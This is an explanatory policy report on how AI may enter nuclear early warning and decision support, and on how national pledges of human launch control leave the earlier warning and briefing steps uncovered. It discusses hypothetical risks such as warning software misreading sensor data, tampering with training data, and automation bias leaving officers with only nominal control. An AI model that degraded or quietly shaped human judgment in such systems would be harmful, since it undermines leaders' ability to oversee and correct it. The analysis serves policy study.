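# AI in nuclear early warning and decision support, and what pledges of human launch control leave open

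## The path from a missile warning to a launch order

Nuclear early warning means detecting a possible missile attack and judging whether it is real, using satellites, radars and the computers that process their data. Decision support is the next step, which is presenting the situation and the possible responses to the leader who can order a launch. Computers have been used in this work since the late 1950s. Artificial intelligence (AI) could now be used in both jobs, particularly machine learning, in which software derives its own rules from examples. The United States, France, Britain and China have promised that humans will keep control of the final decision. How much that promise achieves depends on the steps between the warning and that decision.

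Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) comprises the people, equipment and systems that let a president make informed and executable nuclear decisions, according to *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026). Weapons must always launch when the president orders it, even with half the network destroyed, and must never launch otherwise, and these two demands conflict. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites estimates that NC3 includes about 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space, which the military added gradually over decades. Nearly everything outsiders know in detail concerns the American system, because no other nuclear power has released a comparable body of doctrine, testimony and declassified documents (Wellerstein, 2019, *NC3 Decision Making*).

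### A half-hour timetable

Blair (2019), in *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process*, set out a minute-by-minute schedule for the US response to missiles fired from Russia.

| Minutes after launch | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | Satellites detect the heat of the rocket engines |
| 4 | Warning crews report how confident they are of a threat to North America |
| 4 to 9 | If confidence is medium or high, officers notify the president and dial in advisers |
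| 9 to 10 | The head of Strategic Command briefs the president on the threat and the options |
| 10 to 15 | Ground radars pick up the missiles and crews confirm the attack |
| 10 to 17 | The president hears updates and deliberates |
| 17 to 17.5 | The president names an option and proves his or her identity |
| 18 to 20 | The Pentagon sends the launch order |
| 20 to 22 | Missile, submarine and bomber crews authenticate it |
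| 22 to 27 | US land-based missiles leave their silos |
| 27 to 30 | Russian warheads begin to detonate |

This is how the process is designed to work, and nobody has carried it out for real. It also covers only attacks the sensors can detect. Blair expected stealthy Russian cruise missiles, fired from submarines off the US coast, to reach their targets undetected.

### Detection and the first judgment

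A ballistic missile's engines burn for four to seven minutes after launch, and infrared satellites detect the heat almost at once. Some harmless things can also look like a launch when seen from orbit. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 "Missile Warning and NUDET Detection Operations"* (Hayes, 2026) examines a 2011 instruction, possibly out of date, from US Strategic Command, which runs the US nuclear forces. The instruction lists the aurora and solar glare as typical background noise. It divides the work into detection (spotting a launch against the noise), discrimination (working out whether the launch threatens the United States or its allies) and notification (telling the command centers).

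Conventional software already handles much of this process. In *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*, Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025) write that the warning system automatically raises an alert when data, such as a heat signature or ballistic trajectory, cross a preset threshold. An engineer chose that threshold and can look it up. A machine-learning system would learn from past sensor data what normal activity looks like and flag departures from it, and Saltini and colleagues expect it to do so faster. Their account of where AI could be used is partly inferred because much of the real system is secret.

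Strategic Command wrote in the 2011 instruction that the balance between catching events and issuing wrong reports is adjustable, but that "the anomalous report potential can never be eliminated". Lowering the detection threshold lets the system catch fainter launches but also picks up more glare, and raising it does the reverse. Better software might improve this tradeoff but would not remove it. For regional missile warning, where flight times are very short, commanders have openly chosen speed and accepted more false reports. Warning of an attack on North America has to meet a stricter standard, though both kinds of warning rely on the same satellites.

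By minute four, crews at Strategic Command and at NORAD, the joint US and Canadian aerospace defense command, must report no, medium or high confidence in the warning. An older account in Air & Space Forces Magazine describes NORAD's command director contacting sensor sites around the world at this point, then telling the other command posts whether the launch threatens North America. The crews also weigh information beyond the infrared sensor data. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025), which draws on interviews with former officials, found that a call to the president becomes more likely if other intelligence supports the warning, and especially if the country is already in a crisis with the suspected attacker. Most of the crews' work is ruling out an attack. Hayes cites a figure of six to 20 missiles on an uneventful shift at the satellite control base in Colorado. A machine-learning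 tool could give the crew its own confidence score at minute two or three, and much of the later dispute is about whether the crew would then still form a separate judgment.

### The second sensor

The main technical safeguard against a wrong warning is dual phenomenology, which means confirming an attack with two kinds of sensor that rely on different physical principles. The satellites detect heat, while the radars, in Alaska, California, Massachusetts, Greenland and Britain, detect radio waves reflected off solid objects. Sunlight that causes a false infrared detection leaves no track on radar, so agreement between the two is much stronger evidence than two reports from the same kind of instrument. The Integrated Tactical Warning/Attack Assessment system collates the data, and conventional software calculates each missile's trajectory, likely impact point and time to target. Officers then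 decide whether the combined data indicate an attack. Machine learning could take over combining the data, which engineers call sensor fusion, and could help distinguish real warheads from decoys.

The sources disagree on how binding this practice is. Saltini and colleagues write that in the United States an alert goes out only after at least two independent sensor systems have detected the threat. That is hard to reconcile with the timetable. Knight-Boyle notes that the radars have a range of about 3,000 miles, so they would detect an intercontinental missile roughly ten minutes after launch. In Blair's timeline, the crews report at minute four and the president hears about response options at minute nine. Knight-Boyle adds that a president under severe time pressure might order a launch before the radar data arrive. Most likely, crews need the second sensor to call an attack confirmed,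 but the president can hear of the attack and order a launch before then.

### The conference, the options and the order

Robert Kehler, a retired general and former head of Strategic Command, told Knight-Boyle that officers usually bring in increasingly senior people until the president is on the line. In a massive surprise attack, they would skip most of these steps. They first hold an emergency conference to discuss what is happening. Once the president wants to discuss nuclear strikes, the officer in charge of the Pentagon's command center opens a formal decision conference.

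The conference is a weak check on the president. Blair lists about a dozen senior advisers and commanders who would join if they could get on the line in time, and notes that some have failed to in exercises and real events. Those who join only listen unless the president asks for their views. The president therefore relies mainly on one briefing, in which the head of Strategic Command describes the threat, lays out the responses with their consequences (mainly civilian deaths in Russia) and recommends one. Conventional software at the command centers already helps to display options and consequences quickly. Saltini and colleagues expect AI to go further and propose courses of action within moments, with humans still making the final decision.

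The options are mostly years old by then. Planners start from written presidential guidance, pick targets, match weapons to them and have lawyers review the plans. The result goes into the "black book", which a military aide carries near the president in the briefcase known as the football. After Jimmy Carter complained that the book was too dense for a quick decision, the planners cut it down to something that a later aide compared to a Denny's breakfast menu. A president who dislikes all the options can ask for a new plan. Strategic Command can build one fairly quickly if it involves few weapons, but a new strike with hundreds of them would take longer than a crisis allows, in part because lawyers and planners still have to review it. Machine learning could change when options are written as well as how quickly. Software that continuously generated and re-ranked strike options, as Saltini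 and colleagues envisage, would produce new ones during the crisis.

In the last and most mechanical step, the president reads a code from a plastic card, the command center checks it, and software helps compose a launch message about half the length of a tweet. Crews compare the message's authentication codes with their own, unlock the missiles and fire. The obvious use for AI here is getting messages through a damaged network. Lewis writes in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?* that nobody can countermand the order afterwards, even if the alarm turns out to be false.

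### How long the president has

Estimates of the time a president would have to decide run from two minutes to about ten. According to a 1975 RAND report collected by the National Security Archive (2019), land-based Minuteman missiles would be at high altitude about seven minutes after a presidential decision. With the first impacts at minute 27, the last useful moment to decide is therefore around minute 20, some ten minutes after the briefing. In Blair's schedule the president chooses at minute 17, which leaves seven or eight minutes to decide. The Congressional Research Service's primer on launch authority cites analysts who put the time at less than ten minutes. Lewis allows two or three minutes at best, after subtracting the time it takes to establish that an attack is under way and to assess whether the alarm is false. Missiles from a submarine close to the coast might arrive in half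 the usual thirty minutes, which is before the president decides in Blair's schedule.

The pressure to decide quickly arises because an attack could destroy the missile silos and the command system. Submarines at sea might well survive, and in Blair's timetable they don't begin firing until minute 35 anyway. A president can therefore wait to see whether warheads land, and Knight-Boyle lists doing nothing among the options. The Congressional Research Service describes a continuing debate over whether to keep the option of launching before warheads land. Opponents point to the false warnings of the Cold War and would rather a president had to wait. Defenders reply that a president can already wait, that having both options deters an attacker better, and that no president is likely to read ambiguous data as an all-out attack by Russia. This last argument assumes that the data would look ambiguous.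 If a false warning looked clear and was reported with high confidence, a president would have much less reason to wait.

An American president can order a launch without anyone's agreement. Wellerstein finds that a single leader appears to hold this authority in practically every nuclear-armed state, though secrecy makes this hard to check outside the United States. On paper, committees hold the authority in India and Pakistan. India's prime minister chairs the Political Council, which heads the country's Nuclear Command Authority. Pakistan's prime minister heads its National Command Authority, but Saltini and colleagues describe Pakistan's Strategic Plans Division as the effective authority on nuclear matters. Both countries keep their command centers close to the political capital and have less backup infrastructure.

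### Words for people and machines

Early warning works on a timescale of minutes. *Strategic warning* is a judgment, made days to months ahead, that an adversary is preparing to attack, such as an intelligence finding that bombers are dispersing and leaders are moving to bunkers. Officials and experts often blur the two terms. Saltini and colleagues, for example, classify radars and satellites as strategic warning.

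A *decision-support system* is software that assesses a situation or recommends options and leaves the choice to a person. For example, it might list strike options on a screen beside their expected casualties. With a *human in the loop*, a system can't act until a person authorizes the action. For example, the 2011 instruction required an operator in peacetime to take two separate actions, such as entering the release command twice, before a regional missile report went out, though a site commander could reduce that to one in a crisis. With a *human on the loop*, the system acts by itself unless a person intervenes. For example, an air-defense battery in automatic mode fires at incoming objects unless its operator stops it in time.

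*Automation bias* means relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. In *AI Should Help Nuclear Decision-Makers but Not Make Decisions*, Higgins (2025) describes people who, after working with AI often, stop watching it closely and grow reluctant to override it. This bias can lead to an error of commission, which is following wrong advice. For example, the software labels solar glare a missile, and the officer reports a missile although the radar shows nothing. It can also lead to an error of omission, which is missing what the machine did not flag. In this case, the raw data contain traces of a real launch, but the officer never checks them because no alarm went off. *Algorithm aversion* is the opposite habit of rejecting a machine's advice even when it is right or more reliable than one's own judgment. For example, a crew that sat through a false alarm may dismiss a genuine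 one the next day.

As Higgins warns, human control of the final decision may not be enough, because a pledge about the president's choice at minute 17 does not cover the earlier steps. Those steps determine how confident the warning sounds, what the attack appears to be and which responses the president is offered, and together they may settle the choice.

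## What the human-control pledges cover

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have publicly committed to some form of human control over nuclear weapons. *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, a fact sheet from the US-based Arms Control Association, last reviewed in July 2026, collects their wording and lists nothing from Israel or North Korea. In Blair's timetable, detection, assessment and briefing take about sixteen minutes before the president chooses, and whether a pledge covers those minutes depends on a few words in its text.

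| State | Date | Operative words | Steps covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | June 2022 | "human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times" | Control of the weapons |
| US, Britain and France | August 2022 | "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" | Informing and executing the decision |
| US | October 2022 | "a human 'in the loop' for all actions critical to informing and executing decisions" | Informing and executing |
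| US, Britain, France, Pakistan and others (REAIM Blueprint) | September 2024 | "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" | Informing and executing |
| US and China | November 2024 | "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | The decision only |
| US Congress (section 1638) | Fiscal 2025 | "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" | Executing only |
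| Pakistan | Reply to a 2024 UN resolution | "meaningful human control over nuclear weapons employment decisions" | The decision only |
| China | November 2025 | "all relevant weapons systems are under human control to prevent unauthorized actions" | Military AI in general |
| India | February 2026 | "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control" | Decisions, perhaps including some short of launch |
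| Russia | 2026 | "human involvement and judgment play a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons" | Unclear |
| US | May 2026 | "a human 'in the loop' for informing and executing the President's decisions" | Informing and executing |

Only section 1638 is law. The others are political statements, and the Russian wording comes from an unofficial machine translation.

### Promises that stop at the decision

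When Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in November 2024, they agreed on human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). An official Chinese summary made the same point, as Dawn reported in *Xi says China ready to work with Trump administration for 'smooth transition'*. The agreement covers only the president's final choice. Software could classify the launch, estimate the number of warheads and rank the responses, and both governments would still be keeping the pledge as long as a person made that choice. Biden and Xi also urged prudence in developing military AI, which could apply to warning software but sets no standard for judging a particular system.

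In Section 1638 of the *FY2025 NDAA*, the annual defense act, the U.S. Congress declared that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the functioning of the weapons, the validation of messages from commanders and the principle that people must act to carry out a president's decision. These safeguards all apply after the choice to launch, at minute 17 or later. For the *upstream* steps, meaning everything before that choice, Congress saw opportunities for AI to make early warning networks more secure and planning more efficient.

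In *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*, Encode, an advocacy group that helped develop the provision, describes it more broadly than Congress wrote it. Encode says the policy allows AI in early warning while humans keep the final authorization. On early warning, Congress mentioned only the security of the networks, and it neither endorsed nor forbade software that judges whether a launch is real. Encode also called this the first US policy on AI in nuclear command and control. The Biden administration had already published one in 2022, and the provision was new because it put a policy into law.

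India's foreign secretary, Vikram Misri, spoke in February 2026 of "decisions" in the plural. That may include choices short of launch that Biden and Xi left out, such as raising the alert level, but it doesn't include the information behind those choices. Pakistan asked all nuclear-armed states to endorse "meaningful" human control over decisions to use the weapons. The word "meaningful" suggests that human approval as a formality would not be enough, but states have not agreed on what it means.

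China's arms control white paper of November 2025, as published by its Ministry of Foreign Affairs, addresses human control in a passage on military AI in general, with the stated purpose of preventing unauthorized actions. That purpose would not cover a mistaken launch that a leader authorizes because software has misread satellite data. The white paper's separate passage on nuclear policy, which appears in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Declared Nuclear Policies by NPT NWSs* (2026), does not mention AI. In it, China lists early warning and rapid response among the capabilities it is improving, and promises that units will strictly follow the orders of the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces.

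Britain was the most open about not ruling out AI. In its June 2022 defense AI strategy, it promised political control "regardless of any use of AI in our strategic systems".

### Promises that reach "informing"

Later that summer, Britain joined France and the United States in a broader promise. In *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* (2022), a paper for the August review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the three governments promised human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing" as well as "executing" decisions on nuclear use. In its ordinary sense, "informing" would include the warning crews' confidence report at minute four, the radar confirmation and the briefing with its list of options. France cited the commitment again before the 2026 review conference. French doctrine also makes the president solely responsible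 for assessing the country's vital interests, which reserves for a person at least one judgment that precedes a launch decision.

The American wording has shifted since then. In its Nuclear Posture Review of October 2022, the Biden administration replaced "human control and involvement" with "a human 'in the loop'". It repeated the policy two years later in a framework on AI in national security, as Michael Klare and Xiaodon Liang note in the Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"* (2024). In May 2026 the Trump administration kept "informing" and "executing" but dropped "all actions critical to". The association treats this as a reaffirmation in its fact sheet, and officials probably meant it as one. Taken literally, the new wording is broader, because nobody can exempt a step by calling it uncritical. But it is also weaker, because one person at the end of an automated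 chain might satisfy it, whereas the old wording required a person at every critical action.

More states accepted nearly the same language as in 2022 when they endorsed the "Blueprint for Action" in September 2024, at a summit in Seoul on responsible AI in the military domain (REAIM). Pakistan endorsed it along with the United States, Britain and France, and so accepted a wider commitment than it had made in its own statement. China and India have shunned the REAIM declarations, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2026).

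None of this settles which actions are "critical" or what counts as "involvement". Suppose software discards a thousand heat signals as sunlight or wildfires and shows the crew the remaining three. This filtering affects what the crew believes, but an official could call it routine data cleaning and exclude it from the pledge. Involvement could mean designing the software, supervising it, approving each result or working out the answer independently. The fact sheet quotes a 2012 Pentagon definition under which a weapon has a human in the loop if an operator must select and authorize specific targets. That definition suits the execution of a launch order but not a warning assessment, which engages no target.

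### Two readings of "informing"

A machine-learning tool might report at minute three, with high confidence, that forty missiles are heading for North America. If the officer on duty, who has a minute to report, presses "accept", it is not obvious that a human controlled the action that informed the president.

On an approval reading, a human was in control, because nothing went up the chain until the officer released it. On a checking reading, the officer's approval counts only if they could have discovered that the tool was wrong and reported something else. Otherwise the officer has only *nominal human control*, meaning that the procedure gives a person control but the person has no real ability to reach a different judgment.

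The American phrase is more naturally read as requiring only approval. The tool had to wait for the officer, so a human was in the loop. Approval is also easy to verify from a log of who pressed what and when. Requiring the crew to confirm every detection unaided would remove much of the benefit of a tool that finds faint launches in background glare, because the tool is useful for detecting things the crew cannot see.

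The 2022 paper suggests that human control requires more than a person pressing a button. The three governments promised both control and involvement, and if pressing a button amounted to control, the word "involvement" would add nothing. In the same list, they promised leaders "sufficient time to gather information and consider courses of action in a crisis", which is hard to reconcile with an assessment that people can only accept. Past usage also supports the view that people should be able to check the assessment. Klare and Liang quote an account in which keeping a human in the loop historically meant having someone "verify and analyze the information" from the command systems, deal with technical faults and make the launch decision.

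The three governments described their promise as consistent with long-standing policy, which limits how strictly the promise can be read as requiring people to check the machine's warning. Conventional software already does much of the warning work, so the promise can hardly require people to do every step themselves. A workable requirement would let the machine calculate but give the officer separate evidence, enough time to examine it and the authority to disagree. Even this would be difficult at minute four, before the radars can help. The officer would have to rely on the raw infrared data and other intelligence, or report lower confidence until the radars had a track.

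Human approval also doesn't help when the tool discards a real launch as glare, because an officer can approve only what the software presents. A checking rule could catch this error only if the crew regularly looked at data the tool had not flagged.

The 2022 paper is better read as requiring humans to check assessments, but the later American wording fits a requirement of human approval at least as well. The United States adopted both wordings within three months. According to the fact sheet, the major nuclear powers are not discussing how to put the principle into practice. To show that it met the stricter standard of checking, a government would need more than a log of approvals. It could give trained crews wrong assessments under realistic time limits and publish how many they caught.

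### Russia's objection to undefined terms

Russia argues that such language is too vague to use in international agreements. In its comments on UN General Assembly resolution 79/239, on AI in the military domain, it accepted human control as an important constraint on weapons that use AI and said the human decision-maker bears responsibility for using force. It also suggested several ways to exercise that control. But it opposed terms such as "meaningful human control", "forms and degree of human involvement" and "context-appropriate human control and judgement", because international law does not clearly define them.

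Russia was discussing military AI as a whole, but its complaint applies to nuclear warning too. If a treaty required "meaningful" control without defining it, one state could comply by installing an approval button while another retrained its crews and gave them access to the raw data. SIPRI reports that scholars still disagree about what the phrase requires. It also notes that the United States calls for human "control" in nuclear decisions but human "judgement" over the use of force with conventional weapons. These are good reasons to define the terms, but Russia's objection does not show that they cannot be defined.

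Russia's own pledge is no more precise. In its report to the 2026 NPT conference, Russia promised a decisive role for "human involvement and judgment" in "the field of nuclear weapons", including strict oversight by the top military and political leadership. That field is broad enough to include early warning, but Russia does not say that it does. Russia can describe its own practice in loose language and reject such language in a binding agreement without contradicting itself. Other governments still learn very little from the pledge about what Russian warning officers would do with an AI assessment.

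### The critique and the case for a narrow pledge

Klare and Liang published the Arms Control Association's issue brief four days before Biden met Xi. They wanted the United States to keep its "in the loop" policy and every other nuclear power to adopt it. But they argued that human control of the final decision would leave leaders exposed to errors made earlier, and that leaders might end up "more trapped by AI advice than empowered to navigate crises".

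Part of their case is that developers would have to train warning software on simulations, because nobody has records of a real nuclear war. A program trained on thousands of simulated surprise attacks might learn patterns that exist only in the simulations, an error called overfitting. It could then mistake a conventional strike or a demonstration explosion for the start of a nuclear attack. An enemy could also tamper with the training data. Even a failed attempt might be dangerous, because a government that wrongly believed it had corrupted its rival's software might take reckless risks.

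Other dangers in the brief begin in a conventional war, which no pledge about nuclear decisions covers. The Pentagon plans to integrate its conventional command networks with the nuclear ones where "appropriate". Decision-support software for a conventional campaign might propose striking an enemy headquarters without detecting that it also serves nuclear forces. An officer could then approve what looks like an ordinary strike but that the enemy sees as an attack on its nuclear deterrent. Klare and Liang also worry about drone swarms that could find mobile missile launchers. A country that feared losing its launchers might put more warheads on missiles it could fire on warning, which would leave its leader less time to decide.

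The brief does not estimate how likely these scenarios are. The conventional-war cases are still the stronger criticism of the pledges. A staff officer choosing conventional targets is not informing a president's decision to use nuclear weapons, so even the strictest reading of "informing" would not necessarily cover these cases.

Klare and Liang propose a firebreak to guard against errors in warning. Nuclear powers would keep early warning systems separate from the systems that authorize nuclear use, and a person would have to carry information from one to the other. This would prevent a false alert from setting off a launch automatically, but the person could still pass on a false assessment unchanged, so the firebreak's value again depends on whether that person can check the assessment. They also want the United States to preserve the existing layers of human oversight as it replaces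 old equipment, leave out unnecessary software, and hold talks with Russia and China. For autonomous weapons, they recommend binding rules on human oversight, including automatic shutdown if a weapon loses contact with its controllers. UN General Assembly resolution 80/23 and several reform proposals also address AI in nuclear command and control.

Rivals can agree on the narrower wording. The Edge Singapore reported that Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, called human control over the decision "a good place to start". He added that neither country had seemed about to hand its nuclear weapons over to AI. A critic could reply that the two leaders gave up only something neither of them wanted, but China did accept the narrow wording. It stayed out of the Blueprint, so an American demand to include "informing" might have left the two countries with no statement at all.

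There has been little public follow-up to the 2024 statement. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) finds it unclear whether either country has taken any steps in line with it. The 2026 NPT review conference ended without consensus, according to Flatoff, Liang and Clarke's *NPT Review Conference Falls at Last Hurdle* (2026). On November 19, 2026, Xi, Vladimir Putin and Donald Trump promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but Xinhua's text of their *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) does not mention AI or human control. Two weeks later, the 75 countries committed to abolishing nuclear weapons called for human control at a UN conference that all nine nuclear-armed states boycotted, according to Lederer's *UN conference warns nuclear nations against AI use* (2026).

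## Where AI is known to be used in nuclear warning and advice

In the United States, rule-based software that some experts call AI already helps with nuclear early warning. The Pentagon is also developing or seeking AI to track missiles, combine sensor data and help draft options. Public evidence does not show that American nuclear warning systems use machine learning today, but such use could be secret.

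| Function in the US system | In use | In development or sought | Inferred or proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal processing | Simple AI, probably rule-based | No named program | Machine learning that spots faulty sensors |
| Detection and tracking | Semi-automated detection, with operators who interpret it | Machine learning to reduce false missile tracks | Comparing a heat signature with those of past launches |
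| Sensor fusion | Rule-based software that combines warning data | AI that combines sensor data with intelligence reports | AI on a new Navy data link |
| Strategic warning | "Narrow AI" for intercepted signals | AI that flags early signs of change, a stated aim | Predicting a launch in time to prevent it |
| Drafting of options | Conventional software that displays options | AI-enabled decision-support tools | Software that continuously re-ranks strike options |

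### What experts count as AI

The evidence that AI is already used in nuclear command and control comes mainly from a one-day unclassified workshop in February 2025. Its 30 participants, from government, universities, think tanks and foundations, broadly agreed that AI was already in use, mainly in early warning and signal processing, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025). Signal processing means turning a sensor's raw output into usable data, though the participants may also have meant processing intercepted communications. The federation gave one example from early warning, software that fuses data from several command centers. It called this "classic" AI, meaning a program that follows rules people wrote. It thought the United States was probably exploring machine learning as well, but found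 it unclear whether anyone was considering generative AI.

The example is not AI under a narrower definition. In a background paper for the same workshop, Jon Wolfsthal and Oliver Stephenson wrote that AI in this context generally means machine learning rather than rules written by humans. The software in the example is probably the Integrated Tactical Warning/Attack Assessment system, which Saltini and colleagues describe as automation. If so, the experts agree about what the software does and disagree only about whether to call it AI.

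Wolfsthal and Stephenson also wrote that the military had used "narrow AI tools" for years to process intercepted signals and early warning data, a term that could include machine learning. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* refers to "simpler forms of AI" in areas including early-warning sensors, which sounds more like written rules. The distinction matters for human control because a learned model, unlike a written rule, may raise an alarm without explanation.

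The participants considered early warning a low-stakes use of AI, at least when the software only converts and combines data. They saw more risk in planning, targeting and decision support. They also considered AI output safer when people could check it without time pressure. By that standard, early warning is hardly low-stakes when a crew must judge a warning within four minutes of a launch, even if the software only combines data.

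### Detection, tracking and sensor fusion

Early-warning systems are only semi-automated today, according to Agahi's *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (2026). In 2024 the defense company Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force to reduce false missile tracks. The software uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to assess whether it is likely to be a missile. Agahi still considered the software's success uncertain in November 2026, so it counts as a tool in development.

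Some tracking software already in service is harder to classify. Saltini and colleagues report that the AN/TPY-2 missile-defense radar uses algorithms to distinguish a warhead from the objects around it, but they do not say whether those algorithms were trained on data. For future missile defenses, Space Systems Command, which buys equipment for the Space Force, says that space-based tracking and advanced interceptors "must be integrated with Artificial Intelligence". It signed 20 agreements with 12 companies in late 2025 and early 2026 for interceptors based in orbit, and plans a demonstration by 2028.

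The most detailed public description of AI for sensor fusion is a request for bids from September 2026. The Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, wanted software to combine live video, satellite images, radar data and classified intelligence reports into one picture of space and missile threats. Peck (2026), in *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats*, reports that results should appear within five seconds of the data arriving, preferably within two. The software would attach a confidence score to each alert. It would have to work with an analyst in the loop, with a human on the loop, and in an automated workflow.

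This tool would do much of what the crews do before they report their confidence at minute four. Getting results within seconds could give them more time to check the evidence. But the unit also wanted the software to find patterns "far beyond the capabilities of human analysis alone", and a crew could not easily check a pattern that no analyst can see. Which of the three arrangements applies may depend on how the software is configured, in which case the same product could either meet or break a pledge to keep a human in the loop. The reported request concerned space and missile threats and did not mention nuclear warning by name. Bids were not due until September 24, so the request is evidence of what the Pentagon wants rather than what it already uses.

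Other uses are only proposed or expected. Agahi suggests that AI could compare the heat signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles, or recognize that a warning came from a faulty sensor. Saltini and colleagues expect a Navy data link now in development to include AI, although its manufacturer, BAE Systems, does not mention AI. They infer this from the link's specifications and the general priorities of US Strategic Command. They also consider it highly likely that integration of advanced AI is under way, partly because OpenAI and Anthropic work with the US nuclear weapons laboratories. Those partnerships are weak evidence about early warning because neither involves operating a warning system. OpenAI's is for research at the laboratories, and Anthropic's is for evaluating what its model can do in the nuclear domain.

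### Strategic warning

AI might help more with strategic warning, where analysts have days or months to check a result. According to GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander*, Admiral Richard Correll, who has led Strategic Command since December 2025, told an intelligence conference in Tampa in August 2026 that AI can flag signs of change long before a human analyst would notice them, which would give leaders earlier warning. He also called for combining data from space sensors with other intelligence. He said the United States was "not where we need to be yet" in deploying new technology, and complained that many programs never mature and that agencies keep their data to themselves.

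Correll described an aim and named no system that does this for nuclear warning. The closest tools in use are the ones the military already has for processing intercepted signals, which Wolfsthal and Stephenson say are used both inside and outside the nuclear command system. Processing an intercepted message is also much easier than judging what an enemy intends, which a Soviet computer program tried to do in the 1980s.

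In *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* (The New Republic, June 2026), Daniel Boguslaw argues from government documents, contracting records and commanders' remarks that the military is increasingly integrating AI into systems that predict launches and find targets for "left of launch" operations. These operations try to stop missiles before they take off, through cyberattacks, sabotage or strikes on launchers. If Boguslaw is right, AI could contribute to a nuclear crisis before any early-warning satellite has detected a missile. An official could approve a preemptive strike with conventional weapons based on an AI prediction, without deciding to use nuclear weapons. Boguslaw mostly writes about what may happen soon, so the article is better evidence of the military's direction than of what it has fielded.

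### Tools for drafting options

The clearest official statement about AI advice on nuclear matters came from General Anthony Cotton, Correll's predecessor. In a speech in Omaha on October 28, 2024, he said Strategic Command was developing "AI-enabled human-led decision support tools" to help leaders respond to "complex, time-sensitive scenarios". In the published text, *2024 Department of Defense Intelligence Information System worldwide conference keynote address* (Cotton, 2024), he also promised never to let AI make the decisions. He did not say what the tools would do or whether they would advise the president.

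In a talk the following month, Cotton said that if a president asked how to carry out a plan, he would rather return with options in a couple of minutes than in a couple of hours, according to TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* (2025). He wanted AI to speed up planning, the use of surveillance data and reports on the status of his own forces. He said he did not want a machine like the one in the film *WarGames*, which takes control of the US missiles. Even so, a tool that cuts planning from hours to minutes would help determine which options the president sees. It would also leave planners and lawyers much less time to review a new option.

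Cotton seems to have recognized the problem. In the Omaha speech, he called for research on the "indirect integration of AI into nuclear decision-making processes", unexpected behavior, and errors that spread from one model to another. This is close to the critics' concern about AI's influence on the steps that lead to a decision.

Cotton's written statement to the Senate in March 2025 was the first to include a section on AI and NC3. As Saltini and colleagues summarize it, AI would be "central" to modernization, including data processing, sharing information with allies and decision support, while people would keep the final say over nuclear use. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New STRATCOM Boss Stresses Deterrence in ‘Tech-Saturated’ World* (2025), Correll continued the emphasis on data and technology when he took over. In Tampa, almost two years after Cotton's speech, Correll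 again said that AI could provide decision-support tools, as well as war games that quickly model missions. He did not announce that the tools Cotton had mentioned were in service.

### Old equipment and the plan to connect it

Some workshop participants with government experience doubted that AI would spread quickly through NC3, because much of the equipment is too old to run it and officials are reluctant to take risks with nuclear command. Cotton had also complained about incompatible data formats and long waits for permission to operate new systems. The delay gives the government time to decide where AI belongs before it finalizes the new designs. But the participants knew of no agreed US guidance or metrics for judging a proposed use of AI in NC3, or for comparing it with a safer way to gain time.

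At a 2025 panel that TWZ attended, Air Force and Space Force officers described what they want from the next generation of systems. Colonel Ryan Rose suggested that AI could predict when equipment will need maintenance. Major General Ty Neuman wanted AI to find the fastest and most secure route for a message from the president to the forces, because an operator could not tell which of many routes an enemy had compromised. He also said that a human should stay in the loop because nobody could tell whether an AI system's output was sound if its input data were corrupted. However, the human would help only if they had access to another, uncorrupted source of information.

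The Pentagon also plans to connect NC3 with Joint All-Domain Command and Control (JADC2), its project to link sensors, commanders and weapons across the armed services. Integrating NC3 is the fourth of five lines of effort in the project's strategy, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026). JADC2 has three stages, "sense", "make sense" and "act". AI belongs mainly in the second, where software organizes and analyzes incoming information for commanders. A newer version, CJADC2, adds US allies and partners.

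The strategy shows an intention to connect the networks, but it is not evidence that nuclear warning data already pass through the joint network's AI. Progress is also hard to measure. In 2025 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, recommended that the Pentagon develop a framework to guide its CJADC2 investments and track their results.

### Systems that serve both nuclear and conventional forces

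The same auditors found in 2015 that most NC3 systems support both nuclear and conventional missions, as Saltini and colleagues note. Analysts call this overlap *entanglement*. Cotton (2025) told the Senate in *Statement of General Anthony J. Cotton* that Strategic Command is responsible for nuclear operations, missile threat assessment and global strike. He had said in Omaha that better AI would allow "a more effective integration of conventional and nuclear capabilities".

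It is hard to say what a nuclear-only pledge covers when the same tool serves conventional and nuclear missions. Suppose the military buys a fusion tool to help air-defense crews in a regional war. The crews let it classify missiles automatically because they have only seconds to fire an interceptor. The tool's tracks also go to the command centers that warn of attacks on North America. If it reports a launch that might be nuclear and its classification reaches the president's briefing, the tool is then informing a nuclear decision, though nobody tested it for that purpose or required a person to check its output. Sensors cannot determine in advance which missiles are nuclear, because some can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead.

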